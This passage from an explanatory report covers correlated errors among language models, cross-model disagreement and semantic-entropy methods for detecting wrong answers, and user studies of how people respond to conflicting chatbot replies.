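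Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the overlap on a larger scale, using three datasets:

- answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford
- answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, on a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace
- ratings by 20 models of how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, which makes 1,800 combinations

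For each pair of models on the two leaderboards, they took the questions both models got wrong and calculated the share on which the two gave the same wrong answer. Leaving out right answers matters because two good models agree most of the time simply by being correct.

A four-option question has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrongly at random would match a third of the time. The Helm models matched 60% of the time on average. On HuggingFace, the models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. The match rate exceeded chance for 97.5% of pairs on Helm and every pair on HuggingFace. The résumés had no answer key, so Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the combinations themselves and measured how far each model departed from their ratings. For two typical models from different companies, these departures had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relation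 and 1 means a perfect one.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it is not the share of all errors that a comparison misses. Suppose the two models, each 80% accurate, answer 1,000 four-option questions and are both wrong on 120. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the user gets no warning on 72 questions. On the other 48, they give different wrong answers, so the user sees a conflict. If they matched only at the chance rate of one third, the user would get no warning on 40 questions.

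Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which features of a pair of models were associated with more shared errors. On Helm, the main one was accuracy. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. The regression estimate rose to about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer added only two percentage points. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added nearly seven points and a shared base architecture nearly eight, compared with about five when both models were one standard deviation more accurate.

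Choosing models from different companies gives little assurance that their mistakes will differ. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

There is some reason to discount the finding about accuracy. As a model improves, it stops missing ordinary questions, so its remaining errors increasingly come from questions with one very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Two excellent models would then give the same answers marked wrong even if they had nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and may attract better models. This matters only partly to a user, because a faulty key does no harm outside the test, but when two chatbots choose the same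 tempting wrong answer, the user still gets no warning.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, accounted for the possibility that models make the same errors because they favor certain positions in a list of options. GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it chose option D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and calculated how often their answers would match by chance given how often each model chose each position.

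| Claude model | Questions both models missed | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The counts are tiny, and the result for Opus could be luck. But they are consistent with the much larger leaderboard data, and they come from models made by two rival companies.

### Predicting which models fail together

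In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict which pairs of models share far fewer errors than others. They tested 38 models, which form 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks including GPQA-Diamond.

The measure of shared failure is the share of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one is wrong. Each model answered each question five times, so a pair yields up to 25 comparisons per question. In the opening example, the two chatbots with a 12% overlap are both wrong on 120 questions, and at least one is wrong on 280, which gives a score of 0.43. If their errors were independent, the score would be 40 out of 360, or 0.11.

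Tieman and Markou also corrected for tempting wrong options. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly wrong answers to each question clustered on the same option. They then calculated how much agreement to expect if the pair had nothing special in common. The corrected score is 0 when a pair agrees as much as expected and has a maximum of 1. This standard is stricter than the one Kim and colleagues used, which assumed that a model without knowledge would be equally likely to pick any of the wrong options.

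Tieman and Markou used an ordinary file compressor to predict the score. A compressor shortens text by exploiting patterns that appeared earlier, so if one model's reply makes another's easier to compress, the two replies share patterns. The researchers collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs. They then scrambled the contents of each reply, compressed the pairs again, and removed any similarity that the scrambled versions could account for. This left similarity in how the models order their text, beyond any similarity in the characters they use.

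Models that differed more on this measure shared fewer errors. The correlation between difference and shared errors averaged −0.22 across the ten benchmarks, after allowing for the models' accuracy and for similarity in the meaning of their replies. It was negative on every benchmark and was −0.34 on GPQA-Diamond. The corrected score for shared failure fell by about half, from 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 in the most different, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected.

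These correlations are modest and leave most of the variation between pairs unexplained. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel of dissimilar models gives better answers or better warnings. Their results on meaning are probably more useful to an ordinary reader. Pairs whose replies differed most in meaning had almost the same level of shared failure as pairs whose replies differed least (0.139 and 0.141). Someone who picks two chatbots because they seem to say different things has no assurance that they will make different mistakes.

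### How often leading chatbots contradict each other

When models make the same error, their answers agree and the user gets no warning. How often a user sees models disagree depends heavily on the questions and on what counts as a contradiction.

According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), the startup Product.ai found repeatable factual conflicts in chatbots' replies to 86% of 220 shopping questions. Product.ai's business is checking product claims, so it gains if people doubt what chatbots tell them about products. It put the questions, which covered products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen, to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked each version every question five times and collected 8,794 replies. The conflict rate was 97% for requests to compare two products and 75% for simple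 factual questions.

Eight chatbot versions answered each question, and a question counted as a conflict if their answers contradicted each other on any easily checked detail. The 86% figure is therefore not the rate at which any two chatbots conflict. If each version independently gave an odd detail in just 22% of its replies, 86% of questions would show a conflict. Some of the conflicts were still serious. Of 913 prices that the company could verify, 15% were wrong, typically by $300. The free version of Gemini also contradicted itself, giving inconsistent answers to the same question 29% of the time.

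Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, had no product to promote when they compared two models from 2026. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 for the closing level of the S&P 500 share index on particular days, the scores of NBA basketball games, and the winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all between 2002 and 2024. They reported how often the models differed and one of them was right. Scaled to 1,000 questions, the results are:

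| Question | One model right, the other not | Gemini 3 Flash right | GPT 5.4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing level | 150 | 113 | 37 |
| NBA score | 371 | 347 | 24 |
| Lottery numbers | 165 | 143 | 22 |

The table's counts do not exactly match the number of conflicts a user would see. They leave out questions on which the models gave two different wrong answers, and they may include some that GPT 5.4 declined to answer, as it often did for lottery draws.

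In 347 of the 371 basketball disagreements, GPT 5.4 was wrong and Gemini was right, so the disagreement would be a real warning to someone relying on GPT 5.4 but a false alarm to someone relying on Gemini.

Davidson and colleagues also measured shared errors by asking both models whether statements were true. Both accepted a false closing level for the S&P 500 3% of the time (3.3 times the rate expected if their errors were independent), a false basketball score 17% of the time (2.3 times) and false lottery numbers 40% of the time (1.4 times). Both wrongly rejected true statements 1.3 to 2.3 times as often as expected by chance. The 12% overlap in the opening example is three times the chance rate, which is near the top of the overall range of 1.3 to 3.3.

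The lower multiples may not mean that the models were more independent. Two models that are each wrong half the time would both be wrong on 25% of questions by chance and on 50% at most, so the multiple could not exceed two. The lottery questions were hard enough for this limit to matter.

The results also suggest that it is better to ask two chatbots for an answer than to ask them to confirm one. If a user proposes a wrong basketball score and asks each whether it is correct, both will say "yes" about one time in six. If the user asks for the score without suggesting one, two models that don't know it should seldom give the same wrong score, just as two guessed birthdays seldom match.

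### Which models to compare

A common-sense rule for choosing a panel is that variety in developers and sources of information matters more than the number of models. The evidence supports the claim about number fairly well and the claim about developers only weakly, and almost none of it addresses sources.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes a simple pattern in which extra models add little. The models all fail on the same set of questions and err independently on the rest. The opening example fits this pattern if all models fail on 111 of the 1,000 questions and each is wrong on 10% of the other 889. Each model then makes 200 errors, and any two are wrong together on 120 questions. The table shows the effect of adding models if the user treats any disagreement with the first model as a warning.

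| Models in the panel | Errors caught | Missed warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| 3 | 88 | 112 | 152 |
| 5 | 89 | 111 | 275 |

The third model catches eight more errors and nearly doubles the false alarms. Further models add almost nothing but false alarms. If all errors were independent, a third model would catch 32 more, raising the total from 160 to 192.

Chen proves that knowing how often each pair of models fails together is not enough to tell which pattern applies, because the same pairwise figures are compatible with different rates of failure by the whole panel. Chen therefore measured that rate directly and found that all 67 models, from 21 developers, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise overlaps predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the excess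 is what one would expect if there are some questions that no model can answer correctly.

The format of the questions had a large effect on how often all the models were wrong together. When 52 models answered 130 GPQA-Diamond questions with the options in view, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options and had models write their own answers, no model was correct on 10 of the 79 questions. A user might still see the models disagree on those 10, but none of the answers would be correct.

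Chen found that models' errors were only slightly less correlated between companies than within them (0.46 against 0.53 on a mixed set of tests, and 0.38 against 0.40 on MMLU-Pro). This matches the small effect of a shared developer in the Helm data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison probably exaggerates the models' shared failings. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even perfect forecasters would have highly correlated errors.

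Asking a second model is still much better than asking the first one again. Chen found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of six models of similar accuracy, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. A panel of three different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than three answers from the best one.

The models' similar accuracy was essential. When Chen tried all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models of mixed quality, a majority vote was on average less accurate than the trio's best member, by 10 percentage points on hard questions, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. This makes choosing a panel difficult, because the most accurate models are the ones Kim and colleagues found most likely to share errors, while much weaker ones mostly raise false alarms.

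It is plausible that chatbots using different sources would share fewer errors, but this is largely untested. Two chatbots that read the same outdated page will repeat the same outdated figure, even if different companies made them. But Tieman and Markou tested models without tools, and Davidson and colleagues did not evaluate retrieval, so neither study measured how much separate sources reduce shared errors.

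If a user can compare a chatbot's answer with only one other, the evidence best supports asking a second chatbot of about the same quality, preferably from another company. If there is time for another check, looking up the league's record of a game or the manufacturer's page for a product is likely to help more than asking a third chatbot, because it can expose an error that every model makes.

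## Measuring disagreement automatically

A user can compare two chatbots' answers by eye, but a company that wants to check thousands of answers a day needs software. The software has to turn each set of answers to the same question into a single numerical warning score, which should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

### From several texts to one score

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used method that compares several answers from one model. The same steps work for a panel of models.

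The software first collects the answers, in this case by asking the model each question ten times. It then groups them by meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as one answer. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. A language model, or a smaller program built to detect implication, checks this.

Next, the software combines the groups into a score. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are scattered. If each group k holds a share pₖ of the answers, the entropy is

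H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Semantic entropy is 0 when ten answers all have the same meaning, 0.88 when they split 7 to 3 between two meanings, 1 when they split 5 to 5, and 3.32 when all ten differ in meaning. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that treated every wording as a different answer.

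Finally, someone has to choose a threshold above which the software gives a warning. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.89, which appears to be on the same scale and would be just above the score for a 7 to 3 split. A lower threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms. Developers can measure this trade-off only on questions whose answers they already know.

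Ten answers may not show every meaning the model would eventually produce, so the entropy tends to be too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Suppose ten answers fall into three groups, two of which contain only one answer each. The basic formula multiplies 3 by 10/(10 − 2), which gives an estimate of 3.75 meanings. Two estimates of this general kind flagged wrong answers as well as or better than many scores that are more complicated.

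### When the software misjudges meaning

Many programs compare texts using embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Two texts on the same subject get similar lists, and the software scores how similar they are. "Company X's market share grew by 2%" and "Company X's market share grew by 20%" differ by one character, so their embeddings may be almost identical, in which case the user gets no warning that the figures differ tenfold.

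Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" One candidate answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. The embedding of the correct answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For four-digit numbers the figure was 50%, which is worrying for any comparison of years. These results suggest that numbers have little influence on many embeddings. They do not show how often software would miss a changed number, because the test is harder than noticing that two numbers differ.

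The implication test should catch this error, since growth of 2% does not imply growth of 20%. But it can make the opposite mistake and separate answers that agree. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

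On short factual questions, such mistakes seem fairly rare. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped about 94% of answers correctly. Most errors came from splitting wordy refusals into separate groups.

Long answers, such as biographies, are harder to compare because one may begin with a person's family and another with their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore broke each biography into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then generated three new answers to each question and measured the entropy of those answers.

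### Why asking one model again is not enough

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a better guide to whether it is right than its stated confidence. When Nan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, the share of ten answers that matched the most common one predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the model's stated confidence.

A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of 0, the same as a model that repeats a well-known fact ten times. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for errors that vary by chance, and they note that it does not help with errors learned from training data. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) added the probabilities of individual words to the comparison of meanings and still found consistent, confident errors hard to detect.

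Drawing more answers from the same model does little to solve the problem. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues compared this with drawing answers from several models on trivia questions. Going from 5 to 20 answers per model raised the average AUROC only from 0.74 to 0.77, while a score based on one answer from each of five models reached 0.89. The advantage on trivia was smaller in their main experiment, 0.82 against 0.77, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

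### Comparing answers across models

The method of Hamidieh and colleagues starts with a measure of how similar a model's answers are to one another. Let a₁ to aₙ be the n answers from the model under test, and let s(x, y) be the similarity of two texts. The within-model similarity is the average over all pairs:

W = (1/n²) Σₖ Σⱼ s(aₖ, aⱼ)

The between-model similarity compares the same answers with those of m other models, where bᵢⱼ is answer j from model i:

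B = (1/m) Σᵢ (1/n²) Σₖ Σⱼ s(aₖ, bᵢⱼ)

Three scores follow from these two averages:

- Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 − W, the variation in the model's own answers.
- Epistemic uncertainty is W − B, the gap between how well the model agrees with itself and how well it agrees with the others.
- Total uncertainty is the sum, (1 − W) + (W − B), which simplifies to 1 − B.

W cancels out of the sum, so total uncertainty is just the average difference between the model's answers and those of the comparison models. Some invented figures show how the scores behave:

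| Situation | W | B | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats one answer and the others give different ones | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The model's answers vary, and differ from the others' by the same amount | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Every model repeats the same answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, comparing models would catch an error that resampling would miss. In the last case, neither method gives a warning, even if the shared answer is wrong.

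Hamidieh and colleagues tested five small models from different companies: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each had 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. The researchers used the first 100 prompts from each of ten tasks and checked whether the answers were correct with a larger language model. To keep the comparison fair, they used ten answers in each condition, either all from one model or two from each of the five. The table gives the average AUROC for the five models.

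| Task | Ten answers from one model | Two answers from each of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Questions in a conversation about a text | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| News summaries | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Real search queries | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Trivia | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| A mix of ambiguous and clear questions | 0.72 | 0.75 |
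| Grade-school mathematics | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Questions about scientific papers | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Across the ten tasks, the average rose from about 0.65 to 0.73. Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two larger commercial models on short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

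The score did little better than guessing on questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid answers to those questions. Shared errors may be another reason, since several models can repeat the same popular myth.

The epistemic term was most useful on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right, because their right answers matched while their wrong ones varied. When models succeed on different questions, a right answer often differs from several wrong ones, which raises the score even though the answer is right. Llama was the most accurate of the five at mathematics, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC there from 0.73 to 0.63. But comparison does not always hurt a strong model. On trivia, comparison with the small models still beat resampling for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

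Some earlier systems saved money by consulting a second model only when the first one's answers varied. Hamidieh and colleagues found that, among the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers varied least, the epistemic score was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A system that skipped the second model in those cases would therefore miss errors that resampling the first cannot find.

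In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh recommends choosing models from different companies, which worked better than more complex approaches. One alternative, comparing a model with slightly altered copies of itself, produced smaller gains. That result favours different models over near-copies, but it does not show that models from two companies work better than two distinct models from one company.

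The practical gain was modest. The models correctly answered about 63% of the questions that combine several facts. If the software withheld the 20% of answers with the highest uncertainty scores, accuracy on the rest was 66% with resampling and 69% with total uncertainty.

### Using a second model's surprise

Comparing answers requires every model to write one. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests a method that needs less computation, in which a second model only reads the first model's answer. Software records the probability that the second model assigns to each token, or fragment of text, in that answer. If the probabilities are low, the answer is surprising to the second model.

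In their example, a Llama model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, when the right year is 1941. A Qwen model then reads the question and the answer, and assigns "1942" a low probability. The score, called cross-model perplexity, is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pᵥ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the answer's T tokens, and pᵥ is the probability the second model assigns to each token after reading everything before it. For a one-token answer, the formula reduces to 1/pᵥ, so a token with a probability of 50% scores 2 and one with a probability of 2% scores 50.

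On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the second model's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73 across 15 pairs of models. The figure for the first model's own entropy, which measures how uncertain it was about each token, was 0.59. The gap was much smaller on grade-school mathematics (0.62 against 0.58). On trivia, entropy did better, with 0.73 against 0.66 when the models had a source text to consult and 0.78 against 0.75 when they didn't.

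The format may explain part of this, because an MMLU answer is a single letter and its wording cannot vary. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that on other tasks, the second model may assign a low probability to a correct answer because it would have phrased the answer differently. The two models may also have the same gaps in knowledge. When Qwen read Mistral's answers to trivia questions with a source text, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing.

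Gorbett and Jana also had the second model write its own answer, which software compared with the first model's. This method detected errors better on every test. The next table covers only pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over five percentage points, so its figures differ slightly from the averages above.

| Warning score | MMLU | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | Mathematics |
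|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model's verdict on whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Comparison with the second model's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Getting the better results takes more computation, because the second model has to generate its answer one token at a time. The difference is negligible for a single letter, but a worked mathematics solution can run to 256 tokens. A company that checks millions of answers might therefore prefer the surprise score. An ordinary user, who usually can't see a chatbot's token probabilities, would do better to get a second answer. Direct verdicts gave poor results, which is another reason to ask a second chatbot the original question instead of asking it to approve the first one's reply.

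All these models were small, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, and the best answered only 72% of the MMLU questions correctly. The second model was also at least as accurate as the first in every pair. The experiments therefore do not show how well a weaker model can check a leading chatbot.

### What an AUROC of 0.73 means for a flagged answer

An AUROC of 0.73 describes how well the scores rank wrong answers above right ones. It does not mean that 73% of flagged answers are wrong, because that share depends on the threshold and on how often the chatbot makes mistakes.

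In an invented example, a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The scores of its right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the threshold to flag half the errors.

| AUROC | Errors flagged | False alarms | Chance a flagged answer is wrong | Chance an unflagged answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 100 | 299 | 25% | 17% |
| 0.73 | 100 | 154 | 39% | 13% |
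| 0.90 | 100 | 28 | 78% | 11% |

At 0.73, a flag raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 20% to 39%, so the answer is still more likely to be right. The absence of a flag is only mildly reassuring. If the developer lowers the threshold to catch 160 of the 200 errors, false alarms rise to about 390, and only 29% of flagged answers are wrong.

The flags become less reliable as chatbots improve. If the chatbot gets only 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong and the developer again flags half the errors, about one flagged answer in eight is wrong. Because most flagged answers would be right, it makes sense to check an important one rather than reject it outright.

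### Ambiguous question or missing knowledge

A user can't tell from a disagreement score why the answers differ. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot should ask what the user means. If the chatbot lacks a fact, it should express doubt or look the fact up, as *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out.

Nan and colleagues tried to identify the cause of the disagreement from the answers. When a model's ten answers varied enough to pass their threshold, they gave the answers to a second model and asked it whether the question was ambiguous, the first model lacked some knowledge, or both.

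One of their questions was "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Some answers named Robert Borden and noted that he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen and noted that he took office that month. Both are correct for part of the year, so a useful message would ask the user which part they mean. Another question was how energy changes form in a battery-powered flashlight. Half of the answers started with electrical energy and half with chemical energy. A battery stores chemical energy, so the user needs a warning that the answers conflict on a fact, and rewording the question would not help.

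Nan and colleagues had no answer key for these diagnoses, so they tested them indirectly. They clarified each question, drew ten new answers and measured how far the entropy fell. If the diagnoses were right, it should fall most for questions the second model had labelled ambiguous. On a set with many ambiguous questions, entropy in Llama 3's answers fell by 37% for questions labelled ambiguous and 24% for those labelled knowledge gaps. For GPT-3.5, the figures on that set were 42% and 30%, but on elementary science questions GPT-3.5's figures were only 28% and 24%.

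The differences are in the expected direction but modest. Some of the fall would probably have happened without clarification, because the researchers had selected questions whose first ten answers were unusually scattered. The labels seem to contain some information about the cause, but not enough to identify the cause for a single question.

For knowledge gaps, the second model also identified the missing fact, and the researchers added a short passage about it from the web. On difficult physics questions, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 30% to 72%, but Llama 3's only from 28% to 35%. Of 40 physics and chemistry questions the researchers inspected, the model still got 23 wrong after receiving the passage, usually because of faulty logic or calculation.

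A chatbot that explains why it is uncertain may name the wrong cause. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that models tend to label a question ambiguous and seldom report that they lack the ability to answer it. A user might then waste time rewording a clear question.

Ambiguity can also go unnoticed when it produces no disagreement. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models can settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it consistently, so the uncertainty score stays low. *From Answers to Interpretations* likewise argues that answers can be misleading about ambiguity, and examines the question's possible interpretations instead.

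Information about ambiguity can also help detect errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined this information with uncertainty scores and reached an AUROC of up to 0.90 on trivia questions. The method needs training questions already labeled for ambiguity, which may not exist for many subjects.

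## What readers do with conflicting answers and explanations

Most chatbot users never see a warning score. They see the answers, written in fluent paragraphs, and have to decide what to make of a conflict between them. In most experiments on this, readers who saw a conflict relied less on the AI, but there is much less evidence that they got more answers right.

### Two or three passages that disagree

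Lee and colleagues based an experiment with readers on the five types of difference they had found between ChatGPT replies. The replies were paired and answered 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. To get the second reply in each pair, the researchers repeated the question, reworded it, or asked whether the first answer was correct.

| Type | What differs | Example |
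|---|---|---|
| Main answer | The answer and all its supporting details | China or the United States as the large country that spends most on international tourism |
| Detail volume | One reply makes more supporting points | Only one reply mentions the ethics of raising a chimpanzee as a human child |
| Detail content | The replies make different supporting points | Coffee as an American morning ritual, or as a patriotic alternative to British tea |
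| Detail expansion | One reply says more about the same point | Gluten-free products lack nutrients, or they also contain added sugar and fat |
| Paraphrasing | Only the wording | Two ways of linking coffee to a fast-paced life |

Lee and colleagues expected a difference in the main answer to affect readers most, so they tested passages that gave different main answers and used paraphrases for the passages that agreed.

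Researchers asked 252 participants which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer is the United Kingdom, but ChatGPT sometimes said Germany. In a pilot study, only about 20% of people answered correctly. Participants first gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant called Infomigo. The researchers had edited the passages so that the British and German versions made the same points about universities and research institutions. They varied how many passages were right and their order, creating 14 conditions of 18 people each.

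People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity lower by an estimated 0.16 standard deviations, whether they read two passages or three. One participant asked how anyone could know which passage was accurate. A minority kept a better opinion of the AI because its reasoning seemed sound even though its answers conflicted.

Participants also answered three comprehension questions, about the main answer, a detail that depended on the country, and a detail that was the same in every passage. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, but after statistical controls, conflict was associated with higher scores (β = 0.13). The gain appeared among people who read two passages but not among those who read three. Lee and colleagues suggest that conflict makes people read more carefully, but that three passages are too much to compare. Some comments fit this explanation.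 One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider" the information.

I would be wary of this result.

The scores rose with the share of passages that were right, so they seem to have measured the quality of the passages as well as how carefully people read them. The analysis controlled for that share, but it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the share from the effect of conflict, because passages agree only when all of them are right or all are wrong. With two passages, for example, a conflict always means that exactly one is right. The separate analysis of three passages could distinguish a unanimous majority from a split one, and it found no significant gain.

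The clearest results are about what people did with their first answers. The table covers participants whose first answer differed from the answer in all or most of their passages.

| Passages | People whose first answer differed | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 38 | 36 (95%) |
| All wrong | 19 | 18 (95%) |
| Split 2 to 1, majority right | 38 | 27 (71%) |
| Split 2 to 1, majority wrong | 16 | 11 (69%) |

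When the passages were consistent, 54 of 57 people abandoned their first answer. When three passages split, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer. The 57 include people who read only one or two passages, but of the 21 who read three, 19 switched.

A split made people less likely to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. Over-reliance (following a wrong majority) fell, and under-reliance (not following a right one) rose by about as much. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that readers could tell when the majority was right.

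### How readers choose between passages

Participants who noticed the conflict told Lee and colleagues that they chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that matched what they already believed. Others counted how many passages gave each answer, and one was confident that the answer was Germany because it appeared in two of the three passages.

Logic and fluency could hardly have helped readers choose between the answers, because the researchers had given the British and German passages the same structure and the same kinds of supporting details. Outside the experiment, a false answer can also come with a coherent explanation. A sound argument about strong universities makes either country a plausible answer, but it doesn't show how many Nobel prizes that country has won.

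Prior belief helps only readers who know something about the subject, and few of these participants did. It can also make an answer falsely seem confirmed. One participant thought an earlier answer might be correct because one of the two passages agreed with it. But when an AI gives two different answers, one of them has a good chance of matching what the reader already thought.

Counting is more reasonable in ordinary use, since an answer that a model gives repeatedly is more likely to be right than one it gives once. In this experiment, however, the researchers decided how many passages supported each country, so the count was not evidence of which answer was right. The order of the passages also mattered, as people did worse on the main answer when the first passage they read was wrong.

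Lee and colleagues used their data to simulate AI systems with different levels of accuracy. They recommend showing two answers when a model is not very accurate, but only one when it is right more than 90% of the time, to avoid exposing people to needless errors. That advice is based on a single question about Nobel prizes. A model that is right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often on hard questions, where a second answer would be most useful.

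### When variation looks like knowledge

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested whether seeing the randomness in a model's answers changes how people perceive the model. They recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students. Each person saw GPT-4's answers to one question in three forms: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. After each one, participants filled in questionnaires about their workload, trust in the AI and how human it seemed.

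The form of presentation had no significant effect on any of these measures. In interviews, however, participants described strong and sometimes opposite reactions. One person who had read ten answers about who invented the light bulb thought the variety showed the model was knowledgeable, whether or not every fact was true. Another found varied answers lifelike.

The sharpest conflicts came from a logic puzzle that asks who has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 replies reproduced in the paper begin by naming Keira, so a reader who went with the most common opening answer would have been wrong. Two of those eight later say Clarissa has the elder brother. One participant in this group concluded from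 the different answers that the model "has no idea what it's talking about".

These results probably don't contradict those of Lee and colleagues. With 19 people, a study that compares each person's ratings across conditions can reliably detect only a large difference, roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. Under ordinary assumptions, it would need about 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16. Swoopes and colleagues suggest that their study may have had too few participants.

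The studies also differed in what they compared. Lee and colleagues compared conflicting passages with consistent ones, while Swoopes and colleagues compared ten answers with one. For most of the questions in the second study, the ten answers agreed on the main point. This agreement raised some people's trust. One participant, who had asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, said that getting the same main answer every time would make even a Google search unnecessary. Average trust across people who saw agreement and people who saw conflict could therefore easily show no change.

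If some readers take variety as a sign of broad knowledge, as the interviews suggest, showing them several answers will not always work as a warning. The warning seems most likely to fail when the answers differ in detail, or when the question asks for advice and has no single right answer.

### Contradictions inside one answer

A single reply can also contradict itself. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. Participants who noticed contradictions often asked more questions. One saw ChatGPT date Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, checked the individual facts over three more exchanges, and reached the right answer.

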